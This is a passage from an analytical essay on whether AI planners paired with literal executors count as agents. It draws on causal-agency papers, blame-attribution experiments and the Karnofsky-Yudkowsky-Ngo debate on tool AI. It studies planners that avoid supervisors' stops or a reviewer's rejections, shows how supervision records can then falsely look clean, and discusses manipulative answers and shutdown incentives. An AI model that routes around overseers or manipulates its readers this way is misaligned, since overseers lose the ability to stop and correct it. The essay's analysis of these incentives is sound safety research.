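Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is the actor and critic discussed earlier, where the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor chooses the action with the higher prediction. Suppose action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and action 0 does so with probability 0.2, and that a reward follows with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. The critic predicts $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$ for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. If the two states swap reward probabilities, the predictions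 become 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor chooses action 0. A single agent maximizing expected reward would make the same choices. They prove that this holds for all such probabilities, which justifies the single-agent graph that Kenton and colleagues had offered without an argument.

The toy mouse and its planner together pass the same test, as long as changes reach the planner in time. The coarse model has one variable for the direction the pair takes and one for whether the toy finds the cheese. The pair heads for the side where the cheese usually is, as a single agent would. Setting the pair's rule to "right" in the coarse model corresponds to making the planner print "right" while the toy still follows the planner's output. The predictions match in every case, so the planner and toy together are a non-trivial agent aiming at cheese.

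This merger succeeds because the toy contributes nothing of its own. A faulty toy that always rolled right would still do so after a reversal, whereas a model of a single cheese-seeker would predict that it rolls left. A shared goal is not enough for a merger either. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. They can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone, whereas a single agent making both choices would pick 1 twice. A literal executor is therefore easier to merge with its planner than a partner who shares the planner's goal.

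Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a coarse variable can't be a non-trivial agent if every rule that goes into it is unresponsive, meaning that the rule stays the same whatever the other rules are. The proof assumes that every setting in the coarse model can be achieved in the detailed one, and that the coarse model keeps all the distinctions among the values of the variable's causes. Once the plan is final, both the file and the toy's obedience are unresponsive, so the pair no longer qualifies as a non-trivial agent. In a model that includes the file, the toy alone never qualifies.

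The literal executor also seems to reveal a gap in this result. Suppose the coarse model drops the file and keeps only the toy's direction and the outcome. The toy's rule is still "obey the switch" in every context, so the stated conditions hold. But the toy's direction changes if the cheese moves before planning, so the coarse model contains a non-trivial agent after all. The proof assumes that an unresponsive rule produces unchanging behaviour, which is true only if the coarse model includes everything the rule takes as input. Adding that condition makes the result apply to executors as expected.

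Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, Jørgensen and colleagues changed citizens' preferences about pollution and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. When countries decided by the median vote, the prediction error was 88.6% lower than for a baseline that ignored the changes. When each country followed a randomly chosen citizen, the error was 9.3% higher than the baseline. This may be partly because a random draw is hard to predict.

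The criterion is about prediction, and Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that it captures everything philosophers mean by agency. By the same reasoning, we could merge the planner with the cable that carries its file. The cable would then be part of a system that pursues cheese, but it would be strange to call carrying the signal the cable's action.

### Whom people hold responsible

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how ordinary people judge such cases. In five online experiments, British and American participants read about a user and an AI system whose combined actions led to bank accounts being hacked. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen it.

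One experiment varied who set the goal and who chose the means. Either the user told the system to make money by breaking into the accounts, or the user only asked for money and the system chose to hack, or the system decided on both. Each participant read one version. The paper's counts don't quite agree, since it reports recruiting 159 people and analysing 162. The average ratings were:

| Who set the goal | Who chose the means | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
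|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User | AI | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI | AI | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants' judgments depended heavily on who chose the means and very little on whether the AI also set the goal. The small differences between the last two rows are not statistically significant. When the user had chosen both the goal and the means, participants considered the user the main cause, even though the AI carried out the theft and was closer to the loss.

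A simple counterfactual test does not explain this verdict. In the first version, participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the user or without the AI, yet they rated the user as much more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as lacking the autonomy to refuse, though they did not measure perceived control directly.

Swapping the roles supports this explanation. When an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person obeyed, participants rated the person as more of a cause than the AI, about 84 to 56. A human who carries out someone else's plan could have refused, and people seem to count that against them. This is close to Frankfurt's idea that what matters is whether somebody was in a position to intervene.

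Another experiment is less favourable to Frankfurt. The user asked only for money and then went grocery shopping, leaving the AI unsupervised although its developer expected users to watch it. Even so, participants gave the user a lower rating as a cause than in the earlier version, 38 compared with 51. But this story also introduced the developer, who had skipped safety tests and whom participants rated at 82, and this may have drawn attention away from the user.

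The experiment closest to the case of a planner and an executor split the AI into a language model that worked out the steps and a tool that carried them out. When the user had specified the hacking, participants' causal ratings were 89 for the user, 52 for the language model and 57 for the tool, and the last two did not differ significantly. When the AI had chosen the means, the ratings were 25, 69 and 78. Participants then considered the tool significantly more of a cause than the language model, and also more to blame, by 79 to 70.

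This seems to contradict the view that agency lies with the planner, but the tool was not a literal executor. In the story, it "autonomously retrieved user credentials", which suggests that it made some choices of its own. Even in the versions where the user specified the means, the AI had to find the security flaws itself. None of the experiments included a machine that merely replayed a finished list of steps, so they can't show how people would judge one.

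## What does fixing the plan change about the risk from the planner?

Some proposals for making powerful AI safer would separate planning from execution, with an AI system working out a plan and people deciding whether to carry it out. Supporters say such a system need not be an agent. Critics say the danger comes from the search that finds the plan, so it makes little difference who carries it out. The definitions of agency settle some of this argument, but much of it depends on how developers would train the planner and how capable it would be.

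### Tools that only write plans

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for such systems in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. According to the definitions quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a user, including the action's probable intermediate effects and other actions that would score well.

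Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves him to use or ignore the result. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he says that Google Maps has no utility it seeks to maximise, though he allows that one could fit a utility function to it. This barely weakens his point, because one can fit some goal to any system.

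Eric Drexler developed a similar idea on a larger scale in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that developers could provide very capable AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks instead of as one agent with its own goals. One service might propose plans and others might look for flaws in them, while people made the choice.

In both proposals, a person judges the plan before anyone acts on it. A literal executor such as a 3D printer doesn't provide that check, and neither does a person who does whatever the planner outputs.

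### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued that a planning tool wasn't an obvious solution, though he didn't claim it was the wrong design. He argued that building one safely would take mostly the same skills as building a safe agent, because the two would be more alike in their internal workings than they appeared from the outside.

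Karnofsky sketched his tool as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome with a function built from the user's request, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky objected that real planners can't go through every action. A route planner for a large road network might use an approximate method that guarantees only that its route is at most some known multiple of the length of the shortest one. Which route it prints then depends on the search method as well as on the user's goal.

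Solving harder problems takes more than a shortcut. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but writing a program that solves any position in 20 moves or fewer took about 30 years of research. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to beat humanity at such problems would have to be able to do original research.

Explaining the plan is difficult too. A chess program's reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Rewarding plans that users can understand can cause other problems. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, somebody asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the person will certainly die soon, and the reply drives the person to suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. The answer meets the stated goal through its effect on the reader, without giving them a plan to carry out.

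Yudkowsky left open how much protection a human reader provides. He wrote that he had thought about what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress in stating it precisely.

Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the question in a written conversation in September 2021. Ngo asked about a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down. Yudkowsky asked what would make this safer. If a superintelligent system designs a nanomachine, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. He suggested that the danger comes from the strength of the system's search, not from the details of how it plans.

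Nate Soares, the moderator, raised an objection he expected from some readers, that one system describes a plan and the other carries it out. Yudkowsky agreed that they differ in this way, but said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. In Karnofsky's program, that line would be the last one, with "report" changed to "carry out".

The causal definition supports Yudkowsky on this step. Replacing the human reader with a motor changes the executor's rule but not the planner's, and the planner still responds in the same way to changes in what works. If the planner is an agent with the motor attached, it was already one when a literal-minded person carried out the plan.

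However, the definition doesn't show that the planner is dangerous. The toy mouse's planner also passes the causal test, even though it only multiplies two bracketed terms and checks the sign. Yudkowsky's claim is about strong searches, and he illustrated this limit with a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The program is safe, and its plan useless, because it did no work to find the plan.

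He also warned against looking for the search in the wrong place. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, many parts of its brain change slightly. Later those parts all push towards catching the mouse, although none of them may be searching for anything. Like the steps of a fixed plan, they work together because of their history.

### Ngo's two planners

Ngo thought that this argument conflated two kinds of system. A planner could receive a description of a real or imaginary situation and a goal, then print a plan that would lead from the situation to the goal. Ngo argued that such a planner reasons about consequences without pursuing any, unlike a system that chooses what to print to achieve its own goals.

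Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent thing to build, and thought it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that ordinary training would produce it, and added that describing the real world to it as the "imaginary" situation would recreate the dangerous planner.

The causal test, published the year after this exchange, can distinguish Ngo's two systems. Suppose a delivery company gives a planner a map and asks for a route, but the drivers have mistakenly started turning left whenever the plan says right. The planner learns this, while the map and the question stay the same. A planner that only answers the question "Which turns would lead to this address on this map?" prints the same turns as before, whereas a planner that aims at real deliveries swaps left and right so that the drivers arrive.

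Ngo's distinction marks a real difference between the two planners. Only the planner that aims at deliveries adapts when the effects of its output change. The other planner adapts to changes in the map, so it counts as an agent in a model of the mapped town but not in a model of the real town.

It matters most for failures that work through the reader. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists some for systems that answer questions. Their answers might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world in ways that make it easier to predict. A system would do either only by accident unless its answers depended on the effects of giving them. The answer about the disease is the same kind of failure.

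Ngo's planner, if someone could build it, would avoid these failures but not the danger in the plan itself. When the map is accurate and the drivers follow instructions, both planners can print the same turns, which then have the same effects.

### What a fixed plan can't do

Fixing the plan removes one risk, that the system will adapt to events the planner didn't foresee. A simplified automated van might follow a list of turns and sense nothing, though real ones are far more responsive. If someone stops it in a way the planner didn't foresee, the stop works because nothing can change the route during the run. The van also can't take advantage of an unexpected opportunity, such as an unlocked gate.

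The same inability to adapt can also cause harm. The van, for example, won't brake for a child in the road. A lack of adaptation therefore shouldn't be treated as safety in general. It prevents the run from resisting people, but they still have to notice anything else that goes wrong.

Fixing the plan also protects only in situations the planner didn't foresee. A plan can allow for the risk of being stopped, just as the toy mouse's plan could allow for a possible reversal of the cheese.

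### A route that nobody stops

A new example with made-up numbers shows what follows. A planner has to choose between two routes for the van. The short route succeeds with probability 0.95 unless a supervisor stops the van, which happens with probability $r$. Nobody stops vans on the long route, but it succeeds with probability only 0.80. A stopped van delivers nothing, and the planner's only objective is delivery. The routes are therefore worth

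$$\text{short: } 0.95(1-r) \qquad\qquad \text{long: } 0.80$$

They are equally good when $r = 1 - 0.80/0.95 \approx 0.16$.

| Chance of a stop on the short route | Value of the short route | Value of the long route | Route in the plan | Vans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.903 | 0.80 | Short | 5% |
| 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.80 | Short | 10% |
| 0.15 | 0.808 | 0.80 | Short | 15% |
| 0.20 | 0.760 | 0.80 | Long | None |
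| 0.30 | 0.665 | 0.80 | Long | None |

When $r$ is above 0.16, the plan avoids being stopped, although nothing in the run responds to a stop. As supervisors become more willing to stop vans on the short route, the share of vans they actually stop rises to about 16% and then falls to zero. Supervisors who looked only at their records could easily conclude, wrongly, that the vans no longer needed supervision.

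A driver who could see a stop ahead would be harder to supervise. Suppose the driver can switch to the long route in time and still has a 0.80 chance of delivering. At $r = 0.3$ the driver succeeds with probability $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.905$ and never gets stopped, while the fixed plan succeeds with probability 0.80. The fixed plan also cannot change if the supervisors move to the long route after it is final, though a planner that learns about the move can allow for it in the next plan.

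The planner can behave like this without any drive to preserve itself. MacDermott and colleagues point out that GPS navigation systems are somewhat goal-directed but show no such drive. They hope that such partly goal-directed systems could provide most of the benefits of AI with a fraction of the danger. The delivery planner would fit their description, since it avoids stops only because a stopped van delivers nothing. So the absence of a self-preservation drive doesn't guarantee that a planner won't interfere with supervision.

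The arithmetic is the same whatever the supervisors' reason for stopping vans, but whether the detour is bad depends on that reason. If the short route passes a school and they want vans to keep away from it, the planner has done what they wanted. If they stop vans to inspect the cargo, the planner has defeated the inspection.

The same arithmetic applies to the human reviewer in a tool-AI proposal. If the reviewer rejects short-route plans with probability 0.3 and a rejected plan delivers nothing, the short plan is again worth 0.665, so a planner that aims at real deliveries will submit the long one. This could mean that the review is working, because the planner now proposes what the reviewer prefers, or that the planner proposes whatever the reviewer fails to question.

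### Overrides in the causal graph

Langlois and Everitt studied a more general problem in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). An agent chooses an action at each step, but a supervisor may override it with a different one. They call this a *modified-action Markov decision process*. They found that some common training methods produce policies that ignore the overrides, while others produce policies that avoid, to varying degrees, overrides that reduce the reward.

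Kenton and colleagues redrew this problem as a mechanised graph. The agent's decision $D_t$ affects the state only through $X_t$, the action after any override. The graph has an arrow from $\tilde X_t$ to $\tilde D_t$ because the best decision rule generally depends on how the overrides work. It has no arrow from $X_t$ to $D_t$ because the agent doesn't know, when it makes a decision, whether somebody will override it. Langlois and Everitt's diagram had an arrow from the modification to the policy, which a reader could take to mean that the agent observes each override.

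The delivery example has the same structure. The plan is the decision, the van's actual course is the action after any override, and the delivery is the utility. The planner's rule for choosing a plan depends on the chance of a stop, but the plan itself stays the same if a stop occurs. A fixed plan is even more restricted than the agent in the general problem, which can react at the next step to the state an override produced.

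The arrow from the stopping rule to the planner's rule is not terminal, because the planner would have no reason to take account of stops if the parcel would arrive some other way whatever happened to the van. The graph therefore correctly represents avoiding stops as a means to delivery, not as something the planner pursues for its own sake.

### Examining the planner

*Incentive analysis* identifies the variables a system would gain by influencing. With a fixed plan, one has to apply it to the planner, because nothing makes choices during the run. The result depends on the planner's objective and its model of the world.

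If the planner's model leaves out stops, the planner values the short route at 0.95 whatever $r$ is and always chooses it. At $r = 0.3$, supervisors stop 30% of the vans, as they intended. This planner resembles the trained policies that ignore overrides. It is easier to supervise but delivers only 66.5% of parcels instead of 80%, so a company that judged planners only by deliveries would prefer the one that avoids stops.

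Changing the objective can have a similar effect. If the planner counts a stopped run as worth $c$ instead of 0, the short route is worth

$$0.95(1-r) + cr$$

With $c = 0.95$, this is 0.95 whatever $r$ is, so stops no longer affect the choice. With $c = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, it is 0.965, and the planner would gain by having the van stopped. Yudkowsky mentioned this difficulty in his exchange with Ngo, where he suggested that people try to design an agent that lets them press its shutdown button but doesn't try to make them press it. He expected their attempts to fail. The delivery example makes the problem look easier than it is, because a real planner would have to estimate what every stopped run would otherwise have achieved.

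An inspector cannot identify the incentive from the plan alone, because a list of turns along the long route looks the same whether the planner was avoiding supervisors or roadworks. The inspector could run the planner again with $r$ set to 0 and everything else unchanged. If the planner switches to the short route, the stops influenced the original choice. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of counterfactual adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. The result is informative only if the planner responds to the inspector's input as it would to real information.

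They also warn that incentive analysis based on a graph of a single run can be trusted only if the mechanisms of all the non-decision variables are independent of the other mechanisms. Supervision can easily break this condition. If supervisors notice that the vans prefer the long route and start stopping them there, the chance of a stop depends on the planner's rule. The graph would then have to include the supervisors as decision-makers too, rather than treat stops as chance events like the weather.

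### What depends on training and capability

We can't predict from a definition of agency which kind of planner developers would end up with. Ngo was optimistic because of how they train AI systems. Evolution shaped humans to act in the world, and he expected a system trained mainly to make predictions to lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. In notes that Ngo and Yudkowsky later published with comments, he compared a chimpanzee to an AI trained only to answer questions. Chimpanzees are fairly intelligent but hard to teach science, and he thought it would be similarly hard for such an AI to apply its intelligence to real-world tasks. Most of the risk he foresaw came from systems rewarded for achieving long-term goals in rich environments.

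Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, doubted the comparison because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her to have much more in common than living among chimpanzees and doing science. Yudkowsky's own comparison was with a system that learns to drive red cars. One could in principle make it unable to drive blue cars, but the first system that training produced would probably be able to drive both. Shah (2022) summarises this argument as a claim about the simplest way to obtain plans with a very large impact. In this form, the argument is a prediction about engineering, and it could be false even if the planner were an agent under every definition of agency.

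Ngo's evidence included GPT-3, a language model that could do some reasoning but lost track of what it was doing over long stretches. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks, so GPT-3 is weak evidence about current systems. This doesn't refute Ngo, because his concern was training for long-term goals.

Ngo also asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He had in mind systems somewhat more capable than humans. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system that designs nanomachines, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never completed a manipulative thought. The delivery example partly supports him. The planner accounts for the supervisors only by multiplying once by $1-r$, and that is enough to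 change its route. But the example also shows that a planner with no information about supervisors can't plan around them. It is easy to keep that information from a planner that only compares two routes, but much harder to keep it from one that knows enough about the world to work out that supervisors exist.

A tool also remains a tool only if people keep using it as one. Karnofsky expected AI to develop as a tool because most software makes suggestions. Yudkowsky replied that most software doesn't. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver. In a comment on Karnofsky's original critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator said they would typically write a program to answer a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible.

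*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Karnofsky by proposing a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with explicit probabilities, without choosing actions. Asked about the two routes at $r = 0.3$, it would report probabilities of 0.665 and 0.80, and a person would decide. This works well for two routes, but with billions of possible plans, somebody would have to write a program that asks it about one plan after another and keeps the best. That program and the Scientist AI would together form a planner much like the one in Karnofsky's sketch, though the Scientist AI's predictions might still be more trustworthy than those of a system that benefited from being believed.

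Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail would be an override, like the supervisor's stop. Whether the other system learned to plan around it would depend on how developers trained that system and whether its world model included the guardrail.
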